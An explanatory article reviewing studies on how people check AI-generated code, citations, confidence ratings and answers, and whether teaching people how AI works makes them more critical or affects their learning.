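Researchers who use AI to write code seem to prefer running it to reading it. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8 per cent of their accounts of checking code mentioned running it, and 19.4 per cent mentioned reading it. Only 7.5 per cent described comparing the output with an earlier result, and 2.8 per cent described a set of tests written for the purpose. Running code is a weak check if the user only looks for error messages, because a program that averages the wrong column of a table will still run without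 errors.

Some of the scientists in *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) read AI-written code line by line, but records of their work suggest that some of them still missed errors. One accepted a piece of code and noticed something odd about it only when the interviewer asked. Others relied on the model's explanation of its code.

People who can't read code may see only a description of what it does. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed ten marketing and sales professionals descriptions of the code for eight analyses of sales data, but not the code itself. They checked that the descriptions matched the code, repeatedly warned participants that the AI often made mistakes, and offered a $6 bonus to the three who did best. Even so, participants did not catch any flaw consistently, and every participant missed some of the serious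 ones.

People could spot many of these flaws without technical knowledge. In one analysis, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000, and five of the ten people noticed. In a second survey, with 18 people, the researchers set out the steps more clearly, and eight of nine people noticed. When the researchers also listed other methods the AI could have used, only four of nine noticed, perhaps because the extra text distracted them. The groups are too small to be sure.

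Someone who could have rerun the analysis at $800 and $1,200 would have seen whether either price did better. That is a good reason to expect testing to work better than reading here, but none of these studies compared the two directly.

A finished chart gives users even less to check. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), beginners trusted ChatGPT's charts partly because the charts looked clear, even when they had design flaws that the beginners did not recognise. Professionals may be more demanding. Industrial users in *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026) said their reliance on an answer depended on whether they could inspect the values behind it, which was easier with a dashboard than with a chatbot.

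### Having a source, opening it and finding support

A link helps users catch a wrong answer only if they open it and compare the page with the claim. The customer with the hotel booking, for example, would still have to find the clause that covers their own room.

People trust an answer more simply because it has a link. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some people got relevant citations, while others got citations taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

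Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones. ChatGPT wrote each answer before the researchers' software searched Google for matching pages, so the relevant citations were not the sources of the answers.

The citations appeared as small numbers, and people could hover over one to see the page's address. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10 per cent. Ding and colleagues call this checking, but people could do it without reading anything on the page.

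People who looked at the addresses tended to trust the answers less. Answers with random citations that people had looked at got an average rating of 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. This suggests that a glance at an irrelevant address may be enough to remove the extra trust that citations add. But people chose when to look, so they may have looked because they already had doubts.

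Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found a similar effect in an experiment with 4,927 US adults. People saw Google's AI answers to nine questions on topics such as inflation and vaccines. Links raised their trust and their willingness to share the answer with a friend, and broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones. People who saw links clicked more and spent longer on the results than people who didn't. Those who trusted the answers more spent less time on them.

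Neither experiment measured whether people caught wrong answers. In the experiment with Theta, people who opened a source did better when the AI was wrong, but most never opened one.

Even people who look at the evidence can misjudge it. Some of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants accepted wrong answers because they could see evidence. One wrote that the evidence covered "all the criteria that I can think of". Another participant pointed out that people who follow an agent's citations retrace its search, so they may never see a source that disagrees. None of these experiments recorded whether people who opened a page could tell if it supported the claim.

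### What people think "confidence" means

A confidence rating can save effort if it directs people to the doubtful answers, but they first have to know what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) explored this in *When Should I Trust This?* through interviews, a survey and an experiment.

In interviews in March 2025, eight chatbot users in the US, aged 16 to 29, saw mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects, with ratings such as "high confidence" or "85%". All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, and several said a low rating would prompt them to do more research. Most preferred percentages to words because percentages seemed more exact.

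Participants disagreed about what the chatbot's confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked the answer, and so saw no need to check it again.

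These readings call for different behaviour. Someone who takes 85 per cent as the chance that an answer is right should expect about 15 wrong answers in every 100, which is far too many for medical questions. Someone who thinks that 85 per cent of the answer is accurate should look for the inaccurate part. Someone who thinks the chatbot has already done the checking has no reason to look for errors.

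### How often people say they check

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month. Of these, 94.7 per cent said they checked answers some of the time, 3.9 per cent said they never did, and 1.4 per cent said they always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources, and seeing what other people had said about the topic online. The least common were comparing several chatbots and asking the chatbot how confident it was.

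About four in five respondents believed they had received at least one inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days. When asked why they checked answers, 58.5 per cent said they wanted accurate information for themselves, 52.2 per cent wanted to be sure before sharing it, and 38.9 per cent mentioned important or high-stakes subjects.

These answers may be consistent with how rarely people looked at citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment, because someone who checks one answer in 50 can truthfully say that they check some of the time. People may also be more likely to remember the times they checked than the many times they didn't.

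### Confidence and sources in a large experiment

In June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US chatbot users a screenshot of one conversation. The question was about caring for a snake plant, calculating the acceleration of a block, or dosing a blood pressure medicine, and the answer was either right or wrong. Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw a confidence rating, icons for sources, or sources with a sentence expressing high or low confidence. People rated the answer, learned whether it was correct, and then rated the chatbot again.

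Before people knew whether the answer was right, their trust was slightly higher with a simple confidence label or source icons than with a percentage. But no display significantly raised or lowered trust compared with showing the answer alone.

High confidence made answers seem more accurate, whether or not they were. People who saw a statement of confidence rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. Right answers also scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The stated confidence, which was arbitrary, therefore affected people's ratings about as much as whether the answer was right.

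The acceleration question also shows that visible steps can be of little help. The correct method is to divide the force, 4, by the mass, 2, which gives 2 metres per second squared. In the wrong answer, the chatbot showed that it had multiplied them to get 8. Yet in the same group, the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers was not significantly larger for this question than for the other two, where the chatbot showed no working. Many people may not have remembered the formula.

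Once people learned whether the answer was right, its correctness had a very large effect on their trust. The type of display no longer affected trust, because people no longer needed a clue about the answer. On average, trust fell more after a high-confidence answer than after a low-confidence one, perhaps partly because it had started higher.

The experiment measured people's opinions of a static picture. They couldn't open the sources and had no decision to make, so the experiment doesn't show whether a low rating would have led anyone to check.

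### When a chatbot says it isn't sure

A chatbot can also express doubt in words. Warren and colleagues report that *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found that such phrases affected how much people trusted an answer and relied on it. The effect depended heavily on the exact wording.

Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers. In Li and Aral's experiment, colouring uncertain passages orange lowered trust. Trust fell less when the display also coloured confident passages green.

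Park and colleagues randomly varied how confident an AI's moral reasoning sounded, using words such as "might" in one version and "definitely" in another. Compared with a neutral tone, a confident tone cut the odds that people would report an error by about 40 per cent, but their stated trust stayed the same.

An expression of doubt helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it appears more often with the wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues found some benefit when the wording matched the model's own confidence. If the wording is arbitrary, it can only make people more or less willing to accept all answers, whether right or wrong.

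| Display | What it makes checkable | Measured effect | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning trace** | Each visible step, if the reader knows the subject | People accepted more right answers and about as many wrong ones | Readers overlook missing steps |
| **Agent's log** | The actions the agent recorded | People correctly judged 39 to 65 per cent of wrong answers, depending on the summary | A reasonable process makes a wrong answer look right |
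| **Code or formula** | The result for any input with a known answer | Unknown, because these studies did not compare testing with reading | Code can run without errors and still be wrong |
| **Sources** | Whether a page supports the claim | Trust rose, even with random or invented links | Many people never open the page |
| **Confidence** | Nothing directly, though it can suggest which answers to check | First impressions changed slightly | People disagree about what it means, and it may not match the chance of being right |

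## Whether teaching people how AI works makes them more critical

Many people think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, and many take a link as proof that an answer is accurate. A common suggestion is to teach them how the technology works. Someone who knows that a language model generates text from probabilities would presumably stop expecting it to answer like a calculator, and would check more of its answers.

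Research on older machines gives this idea some support. Rismani and colleagues cite work on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Drivers who understood how the system worked were better at overriding its unsafe behaviour than drivers who only knew how to operate it. The researchers expected to find something similar when people write with AI, but their experiment suggested the opposite.

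### A lesson on how a writing assistant works

Rismani and colleagues asked 48 people to write a cover letter for a customer service job with an AI writing assistant. Pressing the Tab key showed up to five suggestions for continuing the text, which people could insert, edit or ignore. The researchers had the assistant put a grammar or spelling mistake in two of every five suggestions. They chose people who knew little about such tools so that the lesson would have more influence on their mental models.

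Half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also covered how it worked. This version explained that a language model generates the suggestions, that the program filters them before showing them, and that the text already in the letter affects what the model suggests next. Both groups then had 15 minutes to write, or 20 if they asked for more time.

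People who watched the longer video did better on three questions about how the assistant works. But their letters had more language errors per word, as counted by the grammar checker Grammarly. The difference was 0.67 standard deviations, which is usually called a moderate effect. If the error rates in both groups followed a bell curve, a random letter from the longer-video group would have a higher error rate than one from the other group about 68 per cent of the time.

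The researchers then looked at the record of what people did as they wrote. The longer-video group accepted more faulty suggestions per word of their letters. Faulty suggestions also made up a larger share of the suggestions they accepted, but this difference was not statistically significant. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions or how much they edited the suggestions.

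Most people in both groups said afterwards that they had noticed mistakes in the suggestions. Some avoided the faulty suggestions, while others accepted them and fixed the mistakes. Rismani and colleagues suggest that learning how the assistant worked may have made it seem more competent, so people trusted it too much. The longer-video group rated the assistant as easier to use, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of ratings compared. People who heard that the program filtered its suggestions might also have taken this as a promise of quality, though the study did not test this.

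### How strong the evidence is

With only 24 people in each group, a few careless writers could have affected the result. The researchers had planned to compare errors in the letters, but they predicted that the longer video would reduce them. They report a one-sided test, which is only suitable for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test on the same figures gives a p value of about 0.025, which is still significant, but not overwhelmingly so.

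The evidence about accepted suggestions is weaker. Those tests were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for running several of them, which makes a chance finding more likely.

Two-thirds of the people who watched the shorter video were native English speakers, compared with 42 per cent of those who watched the longer one. This could explain part of the difference in errors between the two groups' letters, because Grammarly counted the writers' own mistakes as well as any they had accepted. The researchers found no significant effect of native language on accepting faulty suggestions, but they do not report testing whether it affected errors in the finished letters.

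Researchers who rated the letters on other qualities (relevance, flow and tone) found no significant differences between the groups.

A pilot study with eight people had suggested the opposite. Mistakes appeared in 11 per cent of the suggestions accepted by people who learned how the assistant worked, compared with 22 per cent for the others. Eight people are far too few to settle the question, but results from small groups can easily change, so the main experiment, with 48 people, is only weak evidence that such lessons do harm. It is better evidence against a large benefit, because an improvement as big as the pilot's would probably have shown up.

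### Changing how people picture the AI

In a 2023 experiment, Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave everyone the same chatbot but told them different things about its motives. People who thought it had caring motives rated it as more trustworthy and effective. These ratings measured attitudes, so they don't show whether anyone became better or worse at checking its answers.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* reports two newer experiments in which people watched either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The first experiment, with 470 US adults, also measured only beliefs and attitudes. The companion video made people more likely to think that language models have abilities such as having intentions. Compared with people who saw no video, those who saw the machine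 or tool video were more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted.

The second experiment, with 604 people in August 2025, measured behaviour. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions after seeing answers from Theta, the fictional AI that Kim and colleagues had used to study explanations and sources. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contained a contradiction. In one answer, Theta said people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then said diving there was completely banned.

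Overall, people agreed with Theta 74 to 77 per cent of the time, with no significant difference between the groups who saw different videos. But people who saw the machine video, which explained how a language model generates text, agreed with only 57 per cent of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62 per cent across all the groups. This is some evidence in favour of teaching people how AI works.

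However, half of the self-contradictory answers were right, so agreeing with fewer of them does not show that participants caught more errors. A contradiction is a good reason to look more closely at an answer, but these participants had to choose between two answers and could not look anything up.

In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) tried a different kind of description. They asked 149 people in India and the US to write two short texts with an AI that suggested how to continue each sentence. Some first saw charts that presented the AI as having particular values, for example by showing how it ranked the importance of family, work and religion.

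The AI's words made up 36 per cent of the text from people who saw no charts, and 24 per cent from those who saw the charts before doing anything else. Two other groups answered questions about their own values first, and their use of AI text did not fall significantly. The main test seems to have treated each person's two texts as if different people had written them, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

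This experiment also measured behaviour, but not whether people noticed mistakes. The researchers did not plant errors in the suggestions, and someone can write more of their own text without judging the AI's suggestions any better.

### Knowledge of AI and confidence

People who know more about AI might be better at judging how well they did with its help. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people in the US to answer 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once per question.

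People who used ChatGPT got 13.0 questions right on average but thought they had got 16.5 right. In an earlier study, people who answered the same questions without AI averaged 9.5 and also tended to overestimate their scores, but by less. The ChatGPT users were not much more confident in their right answers (82 out of 100) than in their wrong ones (77).

The researchers also gave people a questionnaire about AI literacy, which covered technical understanding of AI, critical judgement of it and practical use. People who reported more technical understanding overestimated their scores more. The correlation was 0.21, so this accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in overestimation. The other two parts of the questionnaire were not significantly related to overestimation. None of the three was significantly related to how well people's confidence separated their right answers from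 their wrong ones.

Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes the later, published version of the study, which had two experiments and about 500 participants. Half used AI, and the researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, concludes that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". This claim goes further than the first experiment's result, which was a small correlation with one part of a questionnaire, and a correlation can't show that learning about AI made anyone overconfident.

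The questionnaire measured what people thought they knew, which may differ from what they did know. Someone who overrates themselves could report both a high level of technical understanding and a high test score. The Debrief's *Think Your Student Can Pass an AI Literacy Test?* reports that Monash University researchers developed an AI literacy test and found that university students overestimated their ability to use AI. In the Rutgers survey, most daily users said they understood the basics of AI, but they did no better than guessing on questions about it. The result for technical understanding is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a good lesson.

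People who use AI can also underestimate themselves. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared 704 people in five groups, including one that never used AI and others that received feedback meant to make them monitor their own thinking. All five groups underestimated their scores on a final test, by an average of 0.5 to 0.9 points out of 6. The groups did not differ significantly, so the feedback did not noticeably improve people's judgement of their own performance.

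### Knowledge of the subject

People can also check an AI's answer by using what they know about the subject. More numerate students were more likely to suspect a rigged calculator, although nobody had taught them anything about its circuits.

In *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2026) studied 36 students on a graduate data science course, who came from fields as different as finance, music and computer science. Over a semester, the students wrote code to analyse data for four assignments, with Google's Gemini available to help. Students with more experience of programming and data science got better grades, but familiarity with language models did not significantly predict grades.

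An earlier exercise gave students only about 15 minutes for each task. Students with more technical experience outperformed the others when working without AI, but the gap was no longer significant when everyone could use it. With more time, experienced students may have been better able to improve on what Gemini gave them. Ma and colleagues used AI to help analyse records of the students' work and found that experienced students wrote clearer prompts and used Gemini more for planning, while novices used it more to fix immediate problems.

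The course also included a 90-minute demonstration, in which the instructor cleaned a dataset with Gemini and explained when and why each way of using it could help. Students wrote better prompts afterwards, but Ma and colleagues concluded that other skills, such as evaluating Gemini's output, probably need guided practice and feedback. The study had no comparison group that went without the demonstration, so some of the improvement may have come from doing more assignments. The grades also measured the quality of the whole analysis, not how many of Gemini's errors each student caught.

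### Losing a way to check

If people need to know a subject to check an AI's answers, relying on AI while learning the subject could make them worse at checking later. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested how AI affected learning in school mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment ran over four 90-minute sessions at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes.

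One group of pupils practised with GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which, according to Knowledge at Wharton, drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of the answer. The third group practised without AI. All three groups later took a test without AI.

| | Practice, compared with pupils without AI | Later test, compared with pupils without AI |
|---|---|---|
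| **GPT Base** | 48% better | 17% worse |
| **GPT Tutor** | 127% better | About the same |

These percentages are relative. If pupils without AI had averaged 60 out of 100 on the later test, a score 17 per cent lower would be about 50.

Bastani and colleagues say pupils who practised with GPT Base got lower test scores because they used it as a "crutch". The tutor version largely prevented this harm. However, KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils who used the tutor version did no better on the test than those who had practised without AI, despite doing far better during practice.

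A pupil who can't solve a problem alone will probably find it harder to notice when a chatbot gets it wrong. The experiment did not measure this directly, because the final test asked pupils to solve problems, not to judge an AI's answers. The pupils were also still learning the material, so the experiment doesn't show that adults lose skills they already have.

Voinea and colleagues found in their review that calculators have a better record, especially when teachers design lessons around them. GPT Tutor also did less harm than GPT Base because of how its designers made it respond to students. In both cases, the effect depended partly on what the technology left for students to do.

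### What a useful lesson would contain

Understanding how AI works can correct a false belief without helping people decide which answers to check. Someone who learns that a language model generates text from probabilities knows that any answer could be wrong, but still can't tell which ones are. Under the checking rule, a useful lesson would help people judge how often to expect errors, and make their checks quicker or more likely to find them.

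Rismani and colleagues' writing assistant shows the difference. They created its faulty suggestions by telling a language model to include, within the first eight words, a wrong word or a verb that didn't agree with its subject. The table compares three things a lesson about this assistant could have taught.

| What the lesson covers | Example | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| **How the assistant works** | A language model suggests text based on what is already in the letter | People can predict how changing the letter will change the suggestions |
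| **Where it fails** | Two in five suggestions contain a mistake, usually near the beginning | People know how often to expect a mistake and where to look |
| **How to test a suggestion** | Read the first eight words and check that the verb agrees with its subject | People can find many of the mistakes in a few seconds |

The videos mostly covered how to use the assistant and how it worked. The researchers' outline of the videos lists nothing about how often its suggestions contained mistakes or where to find them.

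Other experiments also suggest that warnings should be specific. People still missed serious flaws after Virk and Liu's general warnings that an AI often made mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' warning about an apartment's unusual combination of rooms, however, led people to correct the program's price more. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but the second warning at least directed people to the problem.

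In Gao and colleagues' experiment, people who were more aware of AI's limitations used less of its text, while awareness of where AI is used in technology was not significantly related to how much they used. This is a correlation, and it is about how much people relied on AI rather than whether they caught its mistakes. It still gives some reason to focus lessons on a system's weaknesses.

Teachers rarely know an AI's weaknesses as precisely as researchers who planted them. Teachers would have to test the system on the kinds of task their students will give it, and test it again when the company updates it. Rismani and colleagues point out that such updates can quickly make a mental model out of date. They suggest helping people while they work, for example by showing signs of uncertainty or reminding them to consider whether a suggestion fits their goals.

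Learners also need to practise testing answers. A teacher could give students ten chatbot answers, some of them wrong, and ask which they would accept. The students could check a calculation with an estimate, a spreadsheet formula against a known result, and a factual claim against its source. The teacher would then reveal which answers were wrong and show how a check could have exposed them.

To find out whether the exercise worked, the teacher could give students a new mix of right and wrong answers a few weeks later and compare their results with those of a class that had not done it.
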